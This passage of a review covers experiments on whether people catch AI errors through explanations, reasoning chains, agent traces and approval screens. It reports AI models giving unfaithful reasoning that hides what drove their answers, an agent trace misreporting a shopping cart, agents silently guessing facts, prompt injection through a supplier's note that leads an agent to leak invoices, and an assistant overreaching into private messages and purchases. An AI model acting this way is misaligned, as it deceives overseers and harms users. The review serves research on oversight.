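Language models are harder to show, because their activations don't form pictures. *Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2024) uses a flat diagram instead of a 3D scene. The PatchLens users did not score higher than people who used this site. It runs GPT-2, a small, old language model, in the browser and shows text flowing through it. Visitors can type their own sentences, change how randomly the model picks the next word, and click on a component to see its calculations.

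Cho and colleagues tested the site on 90 people who said they didn't understand generative AI. A third used the site, a third read a popular blog post, and a third watched a popular video. All then answered seven questions without looking back at the material. People who had used the site got 73.3% right, significantly more than either other group. The result applies best to people who make an effort, since the researchers excluded 38 of the original 128 participants for reasons such as spending too little time on the material.

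The video group rated their understanding about as highly as the people who used the site, but scored lower on the quiz. Cho and colleagues suggest that a smooth explanation can make people feel they understand something they can't recall. An immersive tour could have the same effect if visitors only watch. The site's users also did relatively badly on the one component that had no interactive display of its own. This suggests that experimenting helped them, although that component may just be harder to understand.

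The quiz asked only about how a language model works, for example why it has several "attention heads", the parts that relate words to each other. Someone could answer every question correctly and still miss a false statement in a chatbot's reply. There is less evidence for other tools. *NeuroViz* (2026) animates a small network during training. In a study with 31 people, it got higher ratings for usability and trust than four of the six tools it was compared with, and 73% of participants said training seemed more transparent. The researchers did not measure learning, which they left to future work.

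Games can get people to look for faults, even without 3D graphics. In Tensor Trust, an online game made by researchers, each player writes instructions for a language model to guard a pretend bank account, then tries to trick the models guarding other players' accounts. Players produced more than 126,000 attacks, many of which worked. But players know exactly what a failure looks like, because the model outputs "access granted", while a traveller checking a ticket gets no such signal.

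Designers continue to propose 3D worlds for people and AI systems to share. *Spatial UI Architecture Specification (SUAS)*, a draft standard by Ramos (2025), describes houses with libraries and workshops, in which stars represent pieces of knowledge. People and AI systems would open the same file, but people would see the stars and AI systems would read the numbers behind them. Ramos argues that everyone already understands houses and doors. That familiarity should help visitors find their way around, but it won't help them judge what they find, because a brighter star would mean only that the system was more confident.

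As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tested whether an immersive display helps lay people supervise a language model. A fair test would give one group a 3D display and another a flat display with the same information, then compare how well each group told outputs with planted errors from good ones. If each person checked one faulty output, researchers would need nearly 400 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 40% to 50% in the share who caught the error. They could use fewer people if each person checked several faulty outputs.

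## Experiments on explanations and reliance on AI advice

For years, researchers have tested a simpler display, an explanation beside a single piece of AI advice, by deliberately making some of the advice wrong. Participants read the advice, then accept it or give their own answer. In many of these experiments, explanations led people to accept more advice, whether it was good or bad, even though the reasons given for bad advice should look wrong and help people reject it.

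### Looking inside a simple model

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a statistical model. Some people saw only the model's predictions. Others also saw its formula, which in the simplest version added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, then adjusted the total by a fixed amount. Everyone got the same predictions for the same apartments, so any difference between the groups' answers came from the display.

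People who saw the simple formula were better at guessing what the model would predict, but they didn't follow its good predictions any more closely. One question was about a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The formula added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, which made the prediction much too high. People who could see the formula stayed closer to that prediction than people who couldn't.

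The researchers suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd apartment. In another experiment, people estimated every price before they heard of the model, and seeing the formula no longer put them at a disadvantage. The disadvantage also essentially disappeared when a red message pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. But the researchers knew in advance which apartments were odd, and a real system would need a way to recognise them.

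### Explanations that persuade

Earlier studies often found that explanations improved people's decisions, but the AI systems in those studies were usually much more accurate than the people. People can then score higher by agreeing with the AI more often, even if they never read the explanations. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer questions from a law school admission test.

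When the AI gave its advice with a confidence figure, people judged 89% of the beer reviews correctly, compared with 82% for people alone and 84% for the AI alone. Highlighting the words behind the AI's choice did not improve the score, which was 88%. On the beer reviews and the law school questions, explaining the AI's choice made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the effects nearly cancelled out. Explanations prepared by a person did no better overall.

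The book reviews were an exception. Explanations improved people's accuracy on them by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues think this may be because the AI made most of its mistakes on reviews that people found easy. After seeing a few obvious errors, participants may have learned to ignore the AI.

An explanation may not need much content to be persuasive. In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) asked 30 people to use a diet app to plan meals for a mother who disliked salad. One group got empty explanations, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." This group reported about as much trust in the app as the group that got real explanations, and more than the group that got none. When the app recommended salad for lunch, four of the ten people in each explanation group chose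 it, but nobody in the group without explanations did.

With ten people per group, the difference in salads could be due to chance. The empty explanation also included a promise of the best result "since it was calculated by the algorithm". That is a poor reason, but the promise is still information, and people may have responded to it.

Explanations can also make people trust a system too little. In an image-recognition experiment reported in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019), people underestimated the system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) reports that people trusted a trustworthy system less when they were given full explanations than when they were given none, perhaps because the explanations were too long or complex.

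### The average across 106 experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI systems performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people working alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than the better of the two working alone.

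Results depended heavily on who was better to begin with. In one pair of experiments, the AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Bird pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Across all the experiments, people working with an AI did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgement. If so, this would be a problem for oversight by members of the public, because they will often be worse at the task than the system they are checking, and AI systems keep improving.

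Experiments that included explanations did not have significantly better results than those that didn't, and the same was true of confidence figures. This is weaker evidence than a single experiment varying only the explanation would provide, because the pooled experiments differed in many other ways. But it fits the finding of Bansal and colleagues that the good and bad effects of explanations roughly cancel out.

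An average score is also an imperfect measure of safety. Suppose an overseer reviews a thousand actions, blocks the one disastrous action, and wrongly blocks five harmless ones. Accuracy falls from 99.9% to 99.5%, but the overseer may still be well worth having. The meta-analysis shows that adding a person doesn't automatically improve the result, but it doesn't show that people should stop checking AI systems.

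### When checking is worth the effort

Why don't people use explanations to catch more errors? Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they expect to gain. A simple version of their account is that a person checks if

p × q × L > c

where p is the chance that the advice is wrong, q is the chance that checking would reveal this, L is the loss from accepting wrong advice, and c is the cost of checking.

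Suppose a customer asks a chatbot which of two phone contracts is cheaper. The chatbot is wrong one time in ten, a mistake would cost her $60, and checking would always reveal it. Checking is therefore worth $6 to her on average. Reading a long explanation would take time she values at $8, so she accepts the answer without checking. A table showing the two bills side by side would take only $2 worth of her time, so she would use it to check the answer.

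| Display and situation | Expected gain from checking | Cost of checking | Does she check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long explanation | $6 | $8 | No |
| Side-by-side table | $6 | $2 | Yes |
| Long explanation, but a mistake costs $200 | $20 | $8 | Yes |
| Side-by-side table, but the chatbot is wrong only one time in a hundred | $0.60 | $2 | No |

These numbers are invented, and people rarely work out such numbers in practice. The last row shows that, on this account, people will check less as AI systems get better, even if the display stays equally good. Checking also depends on how often the customer thinks the chatbot is wrong, so she won't look at the table if she wrongly believes that it almost never makes mistakes.

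Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account on 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In some versions it also highlighted its path, which crossed a wall whenever the answer was wrong. The highlighted path reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, where checking the path was much easier than solving the maze. It made no clear difference in small and medium mazes, which people could solve fairly easily.

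Written directions such as "left, up, right" were no better than no explanation, even though they described a complete path. When the path changed colour after crossing a wall, the 15 people who saw it accepted none of the wrong answers. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they earned 50 cents for each correct maze instead of one cent.

This is good evidence that a display can reduce over-reliance by making advice easier to check. But mazes are an unusually favourable case, because anyone who follows the path can see every mistake. The pensioner with the wrong tax treaty could read a clear explanation of the treaty and still miss the mistake. In the formula, the explanation lowers c but leaves q close to zero.

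### Making people think first

Another approach is to make people think before they can accept the advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrate. An AI offered suggestions, a quarter of which were wrong. Some people saw its advice and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the advice.

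When the AI was wrong and people saw its advice immediately, they accepted its choice of ingredient to remove 64% of the time and picked the right one 8% of the time. With designs that encouraged thinking, they accepted the wrong choice 48% of the time and picked the right one 27% of the time. People without AI help got 49% right on the same questions, so the bad advice made people much less accurate even with these designs.

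Over all the questions, the two groups with AI advice picked the right ingredient about equally often (56% and 57%). Judging from these figures, people who had to think first did slightly worse when the AI was right (about 67% correct, compared with about 72%). Making people think first could still be worthwhile if accepting a mistake is much worse than rejecting good advice, but the result doesn't show that people became better at telling good advice from bad.

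Buçinca and colleagues found that people tended to resist bad advice best with the designs they liked and trusted least. On average, however, people were only slightly less keen to use the designs that made them think (3.62 out of 5, compared with 3.78), and this gap could be due to chance. They did find those designs more complex.

The benefits may have been greater for people who enjoy demanding thinking. Their over-reliance fell from 77% to 57%, while the fall for other people, from 50% to 37%, was small enough that it could be due to chance. Only those who enjoy demanding thinking showed a clear improvement on the full task, which included choosing a replacement ingredient. But the share of people who correctly identified the ingredient to remove rose by similar amounts in the two groups, 21 and 17 percentage points, so it is too early to conclude that these designs help other people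 less.

Checking an AI system's claims often takes lay overseers more effort than it takes experts, because they have to learn about the subject first. They may also have less to gain. For example, most of the benefit of a volunteer's review of a hospital's AI system goes to the patients. Paying volunteers or telling them what happened to the errors they found might help, but the most promising interface change is to put the fact overseers need beside the claim they are checking.

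Making lay overseers answer before they see the AI's advice will help only if they know enough to give a useful answer. Most people have some idea which foods contain a lot of carbohydrate, but far fewer could guess how a foreign pension is taxed. Even when the method works, users would soon tire of waiting 30 seconds before every click. Buçinca and colleagues suggest interrupting people only for the few decisions where doing so is likely to improve the result.

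### Sources and contradictions in chatbot answers

Chatbots usually give reasons without being asked. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested how these reasons affect people and whether links to sources work better. Each of their 308 participants answered eight difficult questions, each with two possible answers, with help from a fictional chatbot called Theta that was wrong half the time.

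| Shown with Theta's answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Final answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The last column can be calculated from the others because half of Theta's answers were wrong. All the totals are low because the researchers chose questions that most people got wrong. Only the versions with sources led people to accept right answers more often than wrong ones. When people saw an explanation without sources, they rated the justification for a wrong answer (5.51 out of 7) about as highly as that for a right one (5.52).

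The best display also depends on how often the chatbot is wrong. If Theta had been wrong only one time in ten and people had accepted its answers at the same rates, they would have given more right answers with explanations alone than with sources alone (72% against 69%). They would still have missed more of Theta's errors with explanations. A company that measures only overall accuracy might therefore choose the display that is worse for catching mistakes.

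Of the 308 people, 189 never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, people got the right answer 37.0% of the time if they had opened a source and 24.2% of the time if they had been given sources but opened none. More careful people may have been more likely to open sources, so this difference doesn't show how much the sources helped. The sources were real and generally accurate, which users can't always count on.

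Contradictions within an explanation may be a more useful warning. For example, Theta wrote that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would put only about half of them there. People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers with such contradictions, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent explanations. Only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions, and these were accidental, so those questions may have differed from the others in other ways. Still, a tool that highlighted the two conflicting statements would make them very easy to check.

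### Reading a model's reasoning

Many language models also write out their reasoning step by step, called a chain of thought. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people notice when a step is wrong. Each of 800 participants saw one picture with a short description of a social situation, then a model's reasoning about whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. Some of the reasoning was sound, and some had a planted error.

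People reported an error in 69% of the chains of reasoning that contradicted themselves and 66% of those that contained an invented detail, but in only 39% of those that left out an important step. They also reported errors in 15.5% of the sound chains. Readers can see a contradiction in the text, but to notice an omission they have to know what should be there. Omissions were also the most common error when Park and colleagues examined the reasoning of six real models.

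These rates may be higher than they would be in everyday use, because the researchers asked people directly whether the reasoning contained an error. They could also be too low if some readers noticed a gap but didn't consider it a "factual or logical error". Some people who answered "yes" may have had a different supposed fault in mind than the planted error. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) describes a stricter test, in which people must select the faulty step.

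People who agreed with the model's verdict usually trusted the model, and those who trusted it more reported fewer errors. Park and colleagues conclude that trust mainly reflects agreement with the verdict. That may be right, but some of the pattern is reasonable, since a person who finds an error should trust the model less. The study also found that a confident tone made people less likely to report errors.

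A display might make omissions easier to catch by listing what a good answer should cover and leaving a blank for anything missing. Designers would also have to get people to read the reasoning. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), which presents a tool for finding errors in reasoning, surveyed nine users and found that eight reviewed a model's reasoning at least sometimes. But the researchers had chosen people very familiar with such models, so the survey is weak evidence about the general public.

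### Whether the reasoning is faithful

Even a careful reader can't tell from a model's written reasoning whether the model used it. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models sample multiple-choice questions whose answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and gave plausible reasons that didn't mention the pattern.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic added hints about the answer to questions for newer models that reason at length. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. Both companies have since replaced these models, so the rates may not apply to current ones, but the results show that long, detailed reasoning can still leave out what determined the answer.

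Kim and colleagues' method shows that a model can easily justify wrong answers when asked. To produce Theta's wrong answers, they asked ChatGPT why each wrong answer was correct, and it usually gave a consistent justification.

Suppose a traveller tells a chatbot that she likes the look of the Grand Hotel, and it recommends the hotel for its price and location. She could confirm that both reasons are true and still not learn that her remark had determined the recommendation. A better test would be to ask again in a new conversation without the remark. If the recommendation changes, that suggests the remark influenced it, which the chatbot's stated reasons didn't show.

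Whether an unfaithful explanation matters depends on what the user wants to know. If a highlighted path reaches the exit of a maze without crossing a wall, the exit is correct however the AI found it. A traveller can check a hotel's price without knowing why the chatbot mentioned it. But someone who wants to know whether a system flatters its users, treats them unfairly, or will behave the same way next time needs to know what influenced its answers. For those questions, an unfaithful explanation could be worse than no explanation.

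Designers can avoid one source of unfaithful explanations by withholding results from the language model. Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla (2026), in *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare*, built a chat assistant that explains the predictions of a separate, much simpler model of heart disease. The language model chooses which analysis to run, but ordinary software runs it and prints the results in a fixed format. The language model can't misreport the results because it never receives them. The main reason for this design was to protect patients' data.

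Five people with healthcare backgrounds tried the assistant and a conventional dashboard that offered the same analyses. They found the assistant easier to start using, but the dashboard let them see several kinds of information at once. All three who gave interviews wanted a tool that combined the two.

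## Experiments on supervising AI agents

In nearly all of those experiments, people checked one piece of advice at a time. An AI agent instead delivers the result of a long chain of decisions, and its user may not have seen any of them. Most current agents work from start to finish by themselves, and people inspect only the final result, according to Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*

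### Why an agent's work is harder to check

Suppose a family of four asks an agent how much they would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium if they went four times a year. The answer is a single sum of money, but to reach it the agent has to decide which day's prices to use, whether the family lives in Washington State, and what a ticket costs for a five-year-old. The answer looks the same whether the agent looked all of these up or guessed some of them.

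A trace should show when an agent has guessed, but most of a trace has little to do with the answer. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) examined 96 runs by web-browsing agents step by step. The agents took 12 steps on average, and only about three of them contained anything a person would need to check the result. The rest were steps such as loading pages, scrolling and abandoned searches, and a reader doesn't know in advance which steps matter.

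Some important choices don't look like mistakes. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) give the example of dropping incomplete records from a dataset, which may be sensible but changes which people the results describe. They also made 500 small changes to working software, each of which broke a documented requirement while the existing tests still passed. One change made the software give marks for answers with a similar meaning when the instructions required an exact match.

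### What people miss in a trace

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three small studies of this problem by Microsoft researchers. They used Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and shows its plan, its actions, summaries of those actions, and screenshots. In the first study, 12 employees of a large technology company ran three tasks at once. One of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe lists, and ten of twelve answers to an aquarium question were wrong.

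In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price, so it estimated one. Three people noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington. Only two people noticed this, one because the agent asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

The pizza order went wrong in a different way. The trace listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two. Reading the trace more carefully wouldn't have revealed the error, because the trace itself was inaccurate.

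The study shows that people and agents can finish a task together and still get it wrong. It doesn't show how much of this was due to the trace, because it tested no other display and the agent sometimes couldn't do what people asked even after they had found the problem. People also had their own ideas about what counted as an error. One noticed that the agent had found only five of the six tuna recipes and decided that five was probably enough.

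For the second study, the researchers designed three shorter summaries and asked 12 people, eight of whom had been in the first study, to use them to judge finished tasks. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. A citation summary gave a short written justification with links to screenshots. A checklist ticked off the requirements the result had to meet, then listed the assumptions the agent had made, for example that a family buying a museum membership didn't want to bring guests.

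| Summary | Wrong results caught | Right results accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% (9 of 23) | 92% (11 of 12) | 391 seconds |
| Citations | 52% (12 of 23) | 83% (10 of 12) | 390 seconds |
| Checklist | 65% (15 of 23) | 100% (12 of 12) | 525 seconds |

The checklist ranked first in both columns, so it didn't simply make people suspicious. But each summary had its own set of three tasks, and the checklist's set may have contained easier errors. The increases from 39% to 52% and from 52% to 65% also represent only three judgements each. These results justify little beyond a proper test of the checklist, which the researchers ran next.

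### Why a reasonable process misled people

People who accepted a wrong result often explained that the agent's approach was sensible. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable" and that they might have done something similar. They may well have been right about the process. Finding the ticket prices, multiplying by four and comparing the total with the price of the passes is a good plan, but an agent can follow it and still make up one of the prices.

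The trouble is that the plan looks much the same in good runs and bad ones. Suppose half of an agent's results are wrong, and the process looks reasonable in 95% of the right runs and 90% of the wrong ones. The chance that a reasonable-looking run has a wrong result is then

0.90 / (0.90 + 0.95) ≈ 49%

so the user has learned almost nothing by reading it. Now suppose she looks for a screenshot of the price for a five-year-old, which turns up in 90% of the right runs but only 20% of the wrong ones. If she finds it, the chance that the result is wrong drops to

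0.20 / (0.20 + 0.90) ≈ 18%

These numbers are invented, but they suggest why people might catch the fewest errors with a flowchart, which shows the process first and the details only after a click.

The amount of evidence also reassured people. One participant accepted a wrong result because the display showed supporting evidence for every criterion they could think of. This test is reasonable only if the person can think of every criterion, and the error often involved one they had missed.

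Several people felt lost without seeing the process, so these results don't show that designers should hide it. They opened the full trace eight times when using the checklist, compared with four times for the flowchart and twice for the citations. They seem to have needed an account of what the agent did to find the details, even though that account was poor evidence.

### Faster checks and higher confidence

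The final Microsoft interface therefore put the checklist and the trace on the same screen. Clicking a requirement or assumption took the user to the relevant line of the trace and highlighted the relevant part of a screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four results with this interface and four with the standard trace, and half of the results were wrong.

Overall accuracy was 73% with the standard trace and 77% with the new interface, which is a difference of two judgements out of 48. The published averages also make it possible to work out where those two judgements came from:

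| | Standard trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong results caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right results accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when they accepted a right result (out of 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when they accepted a wrong result (out of 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

People caught the same number of errors with either interface. The new one was quicker to use and kept two people from rejecting good results.

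The last two rows are more worrying. With the standard trace, people were less confident in the wrong results they accepted than in the right ones, so rechecking the results they felt unsure about would have caught some of the errors. With the new interface, they were about equally confident in both, so their doubts no longer helped them decide what to recheck.

These confidence figures come from only 11 accepted errors with each display, so the true rise could be close to zero. The catch rate of 13 out of 24 is also compatible with a true rate from about 35% to 72%, so the study could easily have missed a useful improvement. Participants could also search the web and redo the task themselves, which may have reduced any difference between the displays.

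The researchers wrote the checklists by hand, following the agent's own account. If the trace wrongly reported that the agent had met a requirement, the checklist showed a green tick, which could mislead people in the same way as the light at Three Mile Island. This was a fair way to imitate a real product, but an AI system that wrote the checklists would probably add its own mistakes. Sun and colleagues tested eight models on the related task of identifying which decision in a real coding session the user later objected to, and the highest score was 0.52 out of 1.

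Zhang and colleagues found something similar with HANSEL, which picks out the web pages an agent relied on and opens them as live pages, with the agent's filters and search terms still in place. If the agent searched for apartments in the wrong town, the user can see the mistake in the search box and correct it. Fourteen people used HANSEL for four tasks and, for another four, a conventional display with source links and the full trace. If the agent's answer was wrong, they had to supply the correct one themselves.

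On tasks they got right, people took an average of 130 seconds with HANSEL and 168 without it. They gave the right answer in 82% of tasks with HANSEL and 75% without it, a gap that could easily be due to chance. When the agent was wrong, they got 19 of 28 tasks right with HANSEL and 17 of 28 without it. Their confidence rose much more clearly, from 4.8 out of 7 without HANSEL to 6.1 with it. Some participants used the pages to check the answer themselves, but others only confirmed that the agent had done the sort of thing they expected.

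Saving time may matter more than these results suggest. Both teams told participants to check. At home, people may check more when it takes less effort, as the maze experiment suggested. But they may stop checking sooner if a display makes them feel sure after a glance. Neither study can show which effect would be larger. Both teams suggest adding some form of forced thinking, which reduced over-reliance in the earlier experiment with meals.

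### Silent errors that pass the tests

In the Microsoft studies, people judged results they hadn't asked for. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) had 36 people work with a coding agent themselves, on six short Python programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In another two it contained an error that made a visible test fail, and in the remaining two it contained a silent error. Participants had to pass basic tests before handing in their work, and the instructions warned that these tests didn't cover everything.

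One task was to keep a running total of what a customer owed. The agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, but it still passed all the basic tests. Someone who entered a $50 charge and a $50 refund would have seen a balance of $50 instead of zero. Rerunning the example that came with the task would not have revealed the error.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent errors. They missed the other 43, and in 34 of those cases (79%) they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. The researchers traced how far people got with each error:

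| Stage reached | Silent errors |
|---|---|
| Started the task | 71 |
| Did some checking beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the error | 35 |
| Recognised the error | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

People fixed the remaining two errors in other ways. The largest drop is between the second row and the third. Most people did check something, but many reran an existing example or asked the agent to review its own code. A reminder to check would have helped them little, because they needed to know what to check. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that future tools highlight the requirements that no test has covered.

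Programming skill made a large difference. The six beginners fixed 17% of the silent errors, the 23 intermediate programmers 39%, and the seven advanced programmers 57%. The beginners' rate is very uncertain because it represents two errors out of 12. Even the beginners could write simple programs, so a lay overseer who knew no Python would presumably have done worse. Experience with AI agents had no clear relationship with success, although a study of 36 people could miss a modest benefit.

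Some errors were also far harder to fix than others. People fixed 75% of the errors in the billing task and 8% in another task, the two rates used in the earlier example of the ten reviewers. The overall figure of 28 out of 71 therefore depends heavily on which errors the researchers planted.

Asking people how thoroughly they had checked was more useful for predicting a miss than asking how sure they were, which was nearly useless. Sixteen participants fixed one silent error and missed the other. On average, they rated their checking almost one point higher, out of five, for the error they fixed. They also spent longer on errors they fixed (10.8 minutes against 5.8) and paused more between bursts of typing, perhaps because they were reading. Everyone also wore eye-tracking glasses and a heart monitor, but neither reliably predicted who would miss an error.

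### Whether a visible failure keeps people alert

When a test failed, people readily saw that something was wrong. Dissanayake and colleagues wanted to know whether this would also make them more careful with the next task. People fixed 12 of 24 silent errors that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. A failure seems to make people more alert, but the effect seems to fade after a single success.

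That reading may be right, but it rests on 11 tasks from six people. The researchers still found a difference after adjusting for task difficulty, but they call the evidence suggestive. People fixed about 39% of the silent errors that came before the visible failure in the same round. If the failure had made them alert and the effect had then worn off, their rate should have returned to roughly 39%, but it fell to 9%. Either the correct task made them unusually trusting, or the six people and their tasks were unrepresentative by chance.

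A second comparison, between the experiment's two rounds, is more encouraging. Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent errors in the first round. They then saw which of their solutions were correct, and in the second round they fixed 18 of 35. They looked in the right places more often and recognised more of the errors they came across, though they didn't check more often overall. Several said that learning about a failure had made them suspicious.

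Practice could explain some of this, since everyone had already done three tasks and no control group went without the feedback. Participants' confidence also hardly changed. Still, telling people what they missed takes little effort, and a company could occasionally plant an error and reveal it afterwards.

### Watching an agent on manipulative websites

A person can also supervise an agent while it works. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this on websites designed to manipulate visitors, for example with pre-ticked boxes or terms placed where few people look. Twenty-two people did eight tasks by themselves and watched recordings of OpenAI's Operator agent doing eight more. They could pause a recording, let it continue, or skip it if they disagreed with the agent's actions.

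On average across the 16 kinds of manipulation, people avoided manipulation 72% of the time when working alone and 85% when supervising the agent. According to the article's text, the rate improved for 14 of the 16 kinds, but the reported rates show ten improvements, four ties at 100% and two declines. The agent also accounts for some of the higher average, because the researchers chose Operator as the best of six at avoiding manipulation.

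People avoided more manipulation when they supervised an agent than when they did the tasks themselves, but they noticed less of it. They reported no manipulation in 66% of the tasks they supervised, compared with 59% of those they did themselves. Many looked only at the product the agent had picked or the tab it had opened. They often avoided manipulation by stopping the agent when it did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions, without having worked out what the website was doing.

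Stopping the agent at the first surprise is a good rule on manipulative websites, the only kind the study used. On ordinary websites, the rule might make people abandon many harmless tasks, but the study couldn't measure this. The display also didn't help people decide whether to stop. It showed the agent's plan beside its live actions, but 13 of the 22 participants said they had to guess why the agent had made a choice.

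### Deciding at the moment of approval

Many agents ask for permission before they do something with consequences. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe how such a request can mislead. A user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks normal, so nothing in the request shows that sending the file would break the user's rule.

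The researchers gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them harmful, on one of four approval screens:

| Approval screen | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Plus the exact file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Plus the user's original rule and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
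| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Between the first screen and the last, approvals of harmful requests fell from 66 to 29 out of 120, while approvals of harmless ones fell only from 110 to 103. People had therefore become better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious. Few of the displays described so far have had this effect.

Most of the improvement came from adding information. The fourth screen added no facts, but it put one sentence above the buttons to explain what the earlier steps had led to, such as "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows." This may have helped, but after adjustment the plausible effect on approvals of violations ranged from a drop of 20 percentage points to a rise of four. When a violation depended on a link across several steps, people approved seven of 30 with or without the sentence. The analysis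 was not registered in advance. The sentence was always accurate in the experiment, but the software meant to supply it found 89% of the violations in a separate test.

Another 2026 experiment is a closer test of whether laypeople can supervise agents, because it excluded anyone who worked in the software industry. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people supervised a pretend assistant through a day of emails and travel. Of its 18 actions, 11 were part of the job and seven went beyond it, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. One group was asked to approve each action. In the second group, an AI reviewer let some actions through and sent the rest to the person. People in the third group wrote their own rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for things like spending money.

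People who had to approve each action blocked 60% of the overreaching ones, those with the AI reviewer blocked 54%, and those who set their own rules blocked only about 40%. The last group had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most of the decisions came back to them, and they then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they saw. Despite these differences, people in all three groups felt about equally in control.

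The AI reviewer had sent all seven overreaching actions to the user, and people still approved 46% of them. The requests described each action neutrally and didn't mention that it went beyond what the user had asked for, which limits the benefit of finding every problem.

Yan's measure is a little harsh because it counts a phone call to confirm a flight as overreach. Nearly everyone approved the call, probably because they were happy to have it done. If the call is excluded, people who approved each action let through about a third of the overreach. They spent about eight seconds on each decision. Yan also added people to the own-rules group after random assignment had ended, which could have made the groups different. But the study was preregistered, and it gives a useful figure for how much overreach people without software backgrounds let through when they had to approve every action.

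### Which features helped

The best-supported feature shows the user's own instruction beside exactly what the agent is about to do and what went into that action. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, this also doubled the time people took. People using real products may not spend 33 seconds on a request when they get dozens a day.

Making an agent's failures visible is very effective when it's possible. For example, if software compared the airline's record with the traveller's request and displayed a red "dates don't match", she wouldn't have to read the agent's trace. But someone must think of the test beforehand, and *Looks Fine to Me* shows that people readily take a passed test as proof that everything else is right.

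Links to evidence save time, at least when they lead to the exact page and settings the agent used. Neither of the two small studies of these links found a clear improvement in accuracy, though they can't rule one out, and both found that people became more confident. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) warns that most controlled research on oversight uses artificial checking tasks and stand-in measures. This warning applies here, since nearly everyone in these experiments knew that checking was their job.

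The evidence for listing an agent's assumptions is weaker. Participants in the Microsoft studies praised the lists, and a couple used them to find errors, but people caught no more errors with the final interface that included them. The lists are still worth pursuing because they address requirements the user never stated. If the traveller didn't mention luggage, no test will fail when the agent books a fare that doesn't include it. A line reading "Assumed: hand luggage only" would at least give her a chance to object before she pays.

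## Experiments on humanlike and polished design

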